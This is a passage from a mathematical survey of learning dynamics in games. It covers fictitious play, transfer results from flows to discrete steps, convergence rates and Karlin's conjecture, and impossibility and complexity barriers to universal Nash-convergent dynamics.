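
S′ = 1 − S.

Almost every path enters this cycle by the end of its first leg, and S then tends to 1. These paths cannot converge to the equilibrium, where S is ⅔. In a two-player zero-sum game the same calculation gives S′ = −S, because the payoffs at the two best responses cancel. Here those payoffs always add up to 1, so S tends to 1 instead of 0.

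The set S = 1 is larger than a single cycle, so S doesn't identify the limit. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved that best-response dynamics approaches a hexagon. At one corner, the first player plays the mixed strategy (0.13, 0.59, 0.28) and the second plays (0.41, 0.41, 0.19). Each lap around the hexagon takes about 2.29 units of time.

Under the logit rule, J has eigenvalues with real part −1 + 1/(6ε) at the even mix, so the equilibrium is unstable when the noise level ε is below ⅙. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes convergence to the cycle in Shapley's game as surprisingly robust, since it also occurs under the replicator dynamic and multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm in which each strategy's weight grows with its payoff.

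## Carry the result from the flow to step-by-step learning

People and computer programs learn in rounds. A flow is an idealisation in which the rounds are infinitely short. Flows are easier to study because the chain rule gives the exact rate at which a Lyapunov function changes, whereas a finite step can overshoot and raise the function. A convergence proof for a flow therefore needs a second part showing that learning in rounds converges to the same equilibria.

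### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player plays a best response in every round to the average of the opponent's past choices. Let P be the profile of averages after n rounds and b the profile of choices in the next round. The new averages are (n·P + b)/(n + 1), which equals

P + (b − P)/(n + 1).

This is a step of size 1/(n + 1) along best-response dynamics. The continuous version is P′(t) = (b − P(t))/t. To remove the factor 1/t, read the path on a logarithmic clock by setting x(s) = P(e^s). The chain rule gives

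x′(s) = e^s·P′(e^s) = b − x(s),

which is best-response dynamics exactly. Rounds therefore count for less and less: the first thousand cover about 6.5 units of flow time, and the first million only about 13.4. In Shapley's game a lap of the limiting hexagon takes 2.29 units, and e^2.29 is about 9.9, the factor by which the runs grow from one lap to the next.

The players' average choices may converge even when the choices themselves do not. For example, two players in the coordination game can alternate between (Left, Right) and (Right, Left), which is fictitious play with suitable tie-breaking. Their averages approach the half-and-half equilibrium, but they never match, so they always earn 0. In finite zero-sum games, the average payoff does approach the value of the game, a result that Sorin credits to Rivière.

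### Two transfer results

Hofbauer and Sorin proved two results for any process that moves by steps toward current best responses. Both require the flow to have a global attractor.

- If the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, the process converges to the attractor. The sum must be infinite because otherwise the process would cover only a finite stretch of flow time.
- For any distance ε there is a step size α such that a process with constant steps no larger than α eventually stays within ε of the attractor.

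The proof joins the successive positions by straight lines. On each line, the process moves toward a best response to the position where the step began, not to its current position. If steps are small, the two positions are close, so the path obeys the best-response law with a small error. Let T be the time after which every exact solution is within ε of the attractor. Over a window of length T, a path with a small enough error stays within ε of some exact solution that starts at the same point, so it ends the window within 2ε of the attractor. Every late moment is the end of such a window, so the process stays within 2ε of the attractor from then on.

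The argument needs one time T that works for all starting points. In two-player zero-sum games with concave-convex payoffs, the sum of regrets gives such a T, so fictitious play converges to the set of saddle points. Julia Robinson proved the finite case in 1951 by induction, removing one row or column of the payoff matrix at a time.

If players discount the past, so that each round counts ρ times as much as the next one, with ρ below 1, the step size tends to the constant 1 − ρ. Hofbauer and Sorin note that the process then ends up near the saddle points, but that the set of saddle points is in general unstable.

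Matching pennies shows why. Let V = |p| + |q| be the sum of regrets and η the step size. While best responses stay the same, each step multiplies V by exactly 1 − η. When q changes sign, it overshoots zero by at most η, and the new value of V is (1 − η) times the old value plus twice the overshoot. Near the centre, the increases from overshooting offset the decline. With η = 0.01, V does not go to zero, and a rough calculation gives a long-run upper bound of about 0.15.

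Even with shrinking steps, convergence to a set does not imply convergence to a point. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied zero-sum games in which one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive volume and all give every action positive probability. If that player's average play starts outside the region, it does not converge to any single equilibrium, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

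For example, let the row player choose Top or Bottom and earn 1 for (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), 0 for (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), and ¼ whenever the column player chooses Safe. At equilibrium the column player chooses Safe, and the row player chooses Top with any probability from ¼ to ¾. While the row player's average lies strictly inside this range, the column player chooses Safe. Safe gives Top and Bottom the same payoff, so the row player keeps choosing the same row until the average leaves the range. The column player's reply then makes the other row better, and the average crosses back. These crossings continue forever, and each one triples the total number of rounds.

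### Games whose equilibria are not a global attractor

In the coordination game, the smallest global attractor is the whole diagonal, so the results above show only that fictitious play approaches the diagonal. Benaïm and colleagues (2005) proved a sharper theorem that allows errors in each step, provided that the errors vanish or, if random, average out over any fixed stretch of flow time.

By the theorem, the set of points that a bounded process keeps returning to, called its limit set, is internally chain transitive. This means that one can travel between any two points of the set, without leaving it, by following the flow for long stretches with a small jump between stretches, however long the stretches and however small the jumps. In the coordination game, a path that starts at (Left, Left) and makes only small jumps stays near that point, because the flow keeps bringing it back. The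 only internally chain transitive sets are the three equilibria, so every fictitious play process converges to one of them.

For a general Lyapunov function L, Benaïm and colleagues also require that the set of values L takes on the target set contain no interval. Every limit set then lies in the target set, and L is constant on each limit set.

To see why, let v be the lowest value of L on a limit set. By the condition, there are values c just above v that L never takes on the target set. So wherever L equals c, it falls along the flow, by at least some fixed amount after a fixed time, and small enough jumps cannot undo this. A journey with such small jumps that starts where L equals v therefore never reaches a point where L exceeds c. Journeys connect all points of the limit set, so L is at most c everywhere on it. Since c can be as close to v as we like, L equals v on the whole set. L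 is then constant along any flow path inside the set, which is possible only in the target set.

A game with finitely many equilibria always satisfies the condition, but a game with a continuum of them may not. In the game where both players earn the smaller of their two numbers, the potential takes every value from 0 to 1 on the equilibria (t, t). A best response to t is any number from t upward. Suppose each player in round n plays 1/ln n below the current average. These errors vanish, but they lower the averages by about 1/(n·ln n) per round, and these amounts sum to infinity, so the averages can slide down the diagonal as far as we like. When they reach 0.2, both players can switch to 1, which is an exact best response, until the averages climb back to 0.8, and then start the slide again. If they keep repeating this cycle, the potential rises and falls forever, although it never falls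 along the flow.

In other flows, small errors can lead the process away from the rest points. For example, a flow may run clockwise around a circle and stop on an arc of rest points. Errors can carry the process across the arc, and the flow then takes it around the rest of the circle.

A continuum does no harm if the potential is constant on it, as in the two-player public good game. Sard's theorem, which says that a sufficiently smooth function takes only a negligible set of values at its critical points, guarantees the condition in every finite potential game. (Sorin's survey misprints the condition as "non empty interior"; the interior has to be empty.)

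For finite potential games, Monderer and Shapley had already found a direct proof that doesn't use flows. In round n the potential rises by at least 1/n times the sum of the players' possible gains, minus an error of at most K/n² for some constant K. The errors have a finite sum and the potential is bounded, so the gains are small in almost all rounds. Since the averages move ever more slowly, the gains cannot be large in any late round.

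The theorem with errors is needed for stochastic fictitious play, in which random shocks to payoffs make each choice random. The expected step follows the perturbed best-response flow, and the rest is noise with mean zero. With steps of 1/n, the noise averages out with probability 1. Hofbauer and Sandholm used this approach to prove convergence in zero-sum and potential games, among others. In zero-sum games the players' choice probabilities converge too, because the perturbed best response varies smoothly with the averages.

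### Constant steps on a circling flow

The transfer results do not help if the flow itself does not converge. Gradient dynamics in matching pennies, p′ = q and q′ = −p, circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Replace it with steps of size 0.1:

p becomes p + 0.1·q, and q becomes q − 0.1·p.

The new squared distance is p² + q² + 0.01·(p² + q²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies it by 1.01, so 100 steps multiply it by about 2.7. A path that starts at distance 0.1 from the equilibrium reaches distance 1 after 463 steps.

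Smaller steps only delay this. A step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². If the steps shrink like 1/n, the squared distance grows by at most a factor of 3.7 in total, but it never falls, so the path keeps circling.

A step of size η changes L by η·dL/dt plus an error of order η², so the flow must decrease L fast enough to outweigh that error. With the quadratic penalty used earlier, the flow becomes p′ = q − εp and q′ = −p − εq. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by (1 − ηε)² + η², which is below 1 exactly when η < 2ε/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, steps of 0.1 shrink the squared distance by about 1 percent each. With ε = 0.01, the same steps still spiral outward, and only steps below about 0.02 converge.

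The players' average strategies may converge even when their current strategies do not. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies a gradient method with a constant step size on a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with the same strategy and the step size is large enough, then for almost every starting strategy the sum of the regrets of their average strategies after t steps is at most a constant times 1/√t.

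### How fast fictitious play converges

In zero-sum games, the sum of regrets falls at least as fast as e^−s in flow time s = ln t, so under continuous fictitious play it falls at least as fast as 1/t. Discrete play would do the same if best responses never switched, so its slowdown comes entirely from the switches. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) shows that in any finite zero-sum game, a step of size η that leaves the best responses unchanged multiplies the sum of regrets by exactly 1 − η. With η = 1/(t + 1), these factors multiply to 1/t.

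Matching pennies shows how much they slow convergence. Let S = tV, where t is the number of rounds. S stays constant between switches and rises by at most 2 at each switch. A run between switches lasts about S rounds, so if S grows in proportion to the number of switches, m switches take about m² rounds. S is then of order √t, and the gap V = S/t is of order 1/√t.

Rock-paper-scissors follows this pattern exactly. With ties broken in a fixed order, the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, … rounds, as Wang (2025) notes in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. The gap is 0.044 after 900 rounds, compared with 0.0022 at time 900 for continuous play that starts at time 1 with both players on Rock.

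Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at rate 1/√t in every finite zero-sum game. Robinson's proof gives a far weaker bound of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of strategies available to the two players. If each player has 10 strategies, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture for arbitrary tie-breaking. In their game each player has n strategies, and the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's choice and 0 otherwise. With suitable tie-breaking, the gap falls only like t^(−1/n). Their construction is recursive. With three strategies, the row player repeats one strategy while the column player evens out the totals of the other two, and then both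 players replay a slow run of the two-strategy game. The construction depends on breaking ties differently from round to round. With a fixed order for breaking ties, *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) proves Karlin's rate for the same game. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved it for their generalised rock-paper-scissors games under any tie-breaking rule, provided both players start alike.

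In 2025, Wang disproved the weaker conjecture, for fixed tie-breaking or no ties, by constructing a game with 10 strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap falls only like t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, which are played in turn. In phase k, one copy runs for about k² rounds, and the largest cumulative payoff rises by about k, as it would in a new game of that length. The links between the copies then let the next copy start as if in a new game, without reducing the largest cumulative payoff. After k phases, the players have played about k³ rounds and the largest cumulative payoff is about k², so the gap is about 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

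In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for any fixed negative power of t, fictitious play converges more slowly in some game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/k). The result assumes that both players start with a particular strategy, after which every best response is unique. Each game contains the previous one, plus strategies that interrupt its play and reset the relative payoffs at a higher level. With 76 strategies per player, the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. They verified the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

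No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in all finite zero-sum games, even without ties after the first round. The gap still goes to zero in all of these games, by the transfer theorem. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether games with n strategies and fixed tie-breaking can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows, with an exponent that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. They also leave open which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

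Changing the rule can recover the speed of the flow. Markakis and Santorinaios let the players take the step toward their best responses that makes the gap smallest. In rock-paper-scissors with both players on Rock, the best first step is ⅔, which cuts the gap from 2 to ⅔. Paper and Scissors then tie as best responses, and if the players break the tie toward Paper, the best step is zero and they are stuck. Requiring a small minimum step avoids this, and the gap then falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/t, though the constant depends on the game. Optimistic fictitious play instead counts the latest round twice when choosing a best response. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves a rate of 1/t for this rule in zero-sum games with two strategies per player. Experiments suggest the same rate in larger games, but this has not been proved.

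## Whether one method could work for every game

Each convergence proof so far covers one family of games and uses a Lyapunov function suited to that family. A single dynamic that converged to Nash equilibrium in every game, with a Lyapunov function to prove it, would replace all these proofs. Several theorems limit the form such a dynamic could take.

### Players who ignore each other's payoffs

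A dynamic is uncoupled if each player's velocity depends only on the current profile and that player's own payoff function. Best-response and gradient dynamics are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth uncoupled dynamic converges in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium x*. Convergence here means that every path reaches x* and that all eigenvalues there have negative real parts. The result depends on uncoupledness, since the dynamic x′ = x* − x converges in all these games but is not uncoupled, because x* depends on every player's payoffs.

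Their proof uses Jordan's three-person matching pennies, where best-response dynamics cycles. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, write the example in a convenient form. Three players choose numbers between −1 and 1, with payoffs

u₁ = x₁(t₁ − x₂), u₂ = x₂(t₂ − x₃), u₃ = x₃(t₃ − x₁),

where the t's are small constants. In the only equilibrium, all players are indifferent, so x₁ = t₃, x₂ = t₁ and x₃ = t₂. Each player's equilibrium strategy depends on a constant in someone else's payoff.

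When all three constants are zero, the equilibrium is the origin. Changing t₃ to a small number s moves the equilibrium to (s, 0, 0), where player 1's velocity must now be zero. Player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, so under an uncoupled dynamic player 1's velocity at (s, 0, 0) is also zero in the original game. This holds for every small s, so the derivative of player 1's velocity with respect to x₁ is zero at the origin. The same argument applies to the other players, so every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

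Changing t₂ as well shows that player 1's velocity does not respond to x₃ either. Each row of the Jacobian then has at most one non-zero entry, and the eigenvalues satisfy λ³ = k, where k is the product of the three entries. Unless k is zero, at least one of the cube roots has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable.

This does not contradict the convergence proofs for zero-sum games. There a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so no hidden constant can vary.

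Memory and chance can also get around the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if players experiment at random and remember the last two periods, an uncoupled rule can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study a simpler rule in which each player, in each period, randomly either switches to a best response or repeats their last choice. They consider games without ties in which the players far outnumber the strategies available to each. Among such games with a pure equilibrium, the rule reaches one in all but a fraction that shrinks exponentially with the number of players. Potential games make up a vanishing share of the same games, so the rule's success does not depend on a potential. Their result gives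 no bound on how long the players take to reach equilibrium.

### A ring of equilibria

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues let each player's motion depend on everyone's payoffs. They require only that the dynamic is deterministic and continuous and that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. They call such a dynamic Nash convergent if there is a continuous function V that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set.

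They proved that some games have no Nash convergent dynamic. In their example, which goes back to Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), both players choose A, B or C, and a player who chooses the row against an opponent who chooses the column earns:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A is always a best response. B is equally good only if the opponent never plays A, and C only if the opponent never plays C. The equilibria therefore form a closed ring of six straight segments with corners (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). On each segment, one player mixes two strategies while the other plays a pure one.

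Suppose a suitable V exists. V must reach its minimum on the ring, because it decreases along paths everywhere else. By the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, there is then a single time T after which every path is inside a thin tube around the ring. Because the strategy set is convex, we can stretch a disc across the ring and let every point of the disc follow the flow for time T. The edge of the disc does not move, since it consists of rest points, and the interior ends up inside the tube. We could then shrink the ring to a point inside the tube by pulling it across the moved disc. But the tube has a hole through the middle, and a loop that runs once around the hole cannot shrink to a point inside the tube, so no suitable V exists.

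The theorem rules out a global attractor, which a Lyapunov function that is constant on the equilibria and falls along every other path would provide, but it still allows every path to converge to some equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues illustrate this with a flow on the unit disc, x′ = 0, y′ = 1 − x² − y². Its rest points are exactly the points on the edge of the disc, and every other path runs straight up to the edge. No V that is constant on the edge can fall along these paths, because a path that starts just above the bottom begins with almost the value that V must have at the top. A path that starts a distance δ above the bottom takes about ½·ln(2/δ) units of time to reach the centre, so no single waiting time guarantees that all paths are close to the edge, and the edge is not a global attractor.

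Settling for approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), considers profiles at which no player can gain more than ε by switching, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In numerical calculations, the set of such profiles has a hole up to at least ε = 0.09, which closes by 0.12. If every approximate equilibrium has to be a rest point and ε is small enough, the impossibility also extends to all games close to the example, which form a set of positive volume.

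Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, apply a similar argument to the rest points of projected gradient dynamics when payoffs need not be concave. They construct a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs whose rest points are a ring and one isolated point. They conclude that no continuous dynamic that fixes all these points can have a Lyapunov function that is zero at these points and nowhere else. The isolated point alone is enough to prove this, because a continuous flow cannot carry a connected strategy set into two separate neighbourhoods. For the same reason, no such function exists for the three equilibria of the coordination game.

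A function that takes different values on the different pieces may still exist. Soleymani and colleagues build their game from

φ = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂,

with each variable between 0 and 1. If three players each choose one variable and all earn φ, the equilibria are again a ring and the point (½, ½, ½). The potential φ is 0 on the ring and −¼ at the isolated point, and it rises along gradient and best-response dynamics everywhere else. It proves that every path approaches the set of equilibria, although the isolated point is unstable.

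### Walking straight to an equilibrium

The ring game is degenerate because A and C are both best responses to the pure strategy A. In a nondegenerate two-player game, a mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies never has more than k pure best responses. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and their equilibria are isolated points.

Every nondegenerate game has a Nash convergent dynamic. One such dynamic moves every profile x straight toward a chosen equilibrium y, at a speed proportional to the sum of regrets at x. The squared distance to y then falls at every profile that is not an equilibrium. In the coordination game with y at (Left, Left), most paths converge to y, but a path that starts with both players choosing Left with probability 0.2 stops at the equilibrium where both choose Left with probability 0.5.

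This dynamic is useless as an account of learning, because the players would need to know y in advance. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) make the objection precise in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Suppose a fast algorithm could compute the dynamic's velocity at any profile of a two-player game. The velocity at a single profile gives a line that contains the equilibrium y. Along this line, the equilibrium conditions are quadratic inequalities in one variable, and one can find every equilibrium on the line by sorting their roots. One could therefore find an equilibrium quickly in every two-player game.

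P is the class of problems with fast algorithms, meaning algorithms whose running time grows at most like a power of the input size. PPAD is the class of search problems that translate into finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. A fast algorithm for the straight-line dynamic would imply P = PPAD, which most researchers consider unlikely.

Biggar and colleagues also built a dynamic that does not favour a single equilibrium. They cut the strategy set into slabs with parallel planes through every second equilibrium. On a plane, paths head for the equilibrium on it, and inside a slab they turn gradually toward the slab's own equilibrium. Computing this dynamic quickly would also give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and such algorithms are unlikely to exist.

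### When the Lyapunov function is easy to compute

Both of these dynamics are hard to compute because their construction starts from the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also proved that if any convergent dynamic and its Lyapunov function were both fast to compute in all games, then PPAD would equal a class called CLS. CLS consists of the problems that belong to both PPAD and another class, PLS. PLS contains the problems of finding a local optimum by repeated improvement, where each improvement is easy to compute but a huge number of them may be needed. Researchers widely believe that CLS is smaller than PPAD.

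Suppose that fast algorithms compute the next profile f(x) and the value V(x), that each step lowers V unless x is an equilibrium, and that f leaves equilibria where they are. The profiles are lists of fractions of limited length. The proof turns the search for an equilibrium into a standard PLS problem:

1. Encode each profile as one whole number. Its leading digits record how far V(x) lies below a fixed upper limit, and the remaining digits record x itself.
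2. Let C be the function that replaces the code of x with the code of f(x). It leaves numbers that are not valid codes unchanged, except that it sends 0 to the code of some starting profile. Since V falls at each step, C raises the code of every profile that is not an equilibrium.
3. Solve the PLS problem for C, which is to find a number n that C raises to a number that C leaves unchanged.
4. Decode C(n). It represents a profile z with f(z) = z, and z is a Nash equilibrium.

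Finding a Nash equilibrium would therefore be a PLS problem. Every problem in PPAD reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium, so PPAD would lie inside PLS and so would equal CLS.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics move in steps between limited-precision profiles and end exactly at an equilibrium. A flow such as best-response dynamics often only approaches an equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Still, the theorem may explain why the functions in earlier sections work only for special families, since potentials, sums of regrets and the dynamics used with them are all easy to compute.

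Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, even without a Lyapunov function, P would equal PPAD if any dynamic that is fast to compute at each profile converged to equilibrium in every game. This is harder to prove because the dynamic might take exponentially many steps, in which case following it would not give a fast algorithm.

They also showed that one natural proof strategy fails. Suppose a prover may ask for the dynamic's next step at a limited number of profiles and must then name an approximate equilibrium. An adversary can answer with tiny steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which the prover could have computed alone. If P and PPAD differ, then in some games the adversary can afterwards exhibit a convergent dynamic that agrees with all these answers and elsewhere leads straight to an equilibrium. A proof of the conjecture would therefore need to use more than the answers to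 such questions.

### Conley's theorem

A Lyapunov function always exists if the target does not have to be the set of Nash equilibria. Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every flow on a compact space has one whose target is the chain-recurrent set. A point belongs to this set if one can return to it by following the flow with occasional small jumps, as in the definition of internally chain transitive sets. The set includes all rest points and cycles. Conley's function is continuous, falls along every path outside the set, is constant on each connected piece of it, and takes different values on different pieces.

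The proof builds this function from the flow's attractors. For each attractor A, let R be the set of points whose paths do not approach A. There is a continuous function that equals 0 on A and 1 on R and decreases along every path in between. A flow has at most countably many attractors, so the proof adds up these functions with weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. A point is chain recurrent exactly when it lies in A or R for every attractor, so the sum decreases along the path of every other point.

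In rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −2, the chain-recurrent set of best-response dynamics consists of the equilibrium and the Shapley triangle. The function |V| from that example is a Lyapunov function of Conley's kind. In the flow that runs straight up the disc, every point is chain recurrent, because from any point one can follow the flow to the edge, make small jumps around the edge to the bottom, and step onto a path that leads back to the starting point. Conley's function is therefore constant on the whole disc and gives no information.

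Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed treating the chain-recurrent set of a learning dynamic as the outcome of the game. They showed that, under the replicator dynamic, this set consists of exactly the rest points in potential games but is the entire strategy set in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the interior paths are closed loops around the equilibrium, and small jumps from one loop to the next can lead from any profile to any other.

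A chain-recurrent set that includes every profile cannot be used to predict play. The set depends heavily on the dynamic, since in matching pennies only the equilibrium is chain recurrent under best-response dynamics. Milionis and colleagues (2022) also objected that a small change to the dynamic can change the set completely. Under gradient dynamics in matching pennies, for example, every profile within the unit circle is chain recurrent without a penalty, but with any quadratic penalty, however small, only the equilibrium is.

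Later work focuses on sink chain components, the pieces that a path cannot leave even with arbitrarily small jumps. In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022), Biggar and Shames proved that the replicator dynamic always has at least one. They compare these components with a graph whose arrows join pure profiles, each pointing in the direction in which a single player gains by switching. In *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), they proved that a zero-sum game has exactly one sink chain component. It is the whole strategy set if and only if a path of arrows leads from every pure profile to every other, as in matching pennies.

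The graph is much easier to analyze than the flow. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) note that a general flow can have infinitely many chain-recurrent pieces of unlimited complexity, but an algorithm can find the graph's sinks in time nearly proportional to the size of the game. They propose describing a game by the probability that a noisy version of the replicator dynamic ends up in each sink, given the probability of each starting profile. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can find the attractors of the replicator dynamic itself in every game, but Biggar and colleagues conjecture that one exists.
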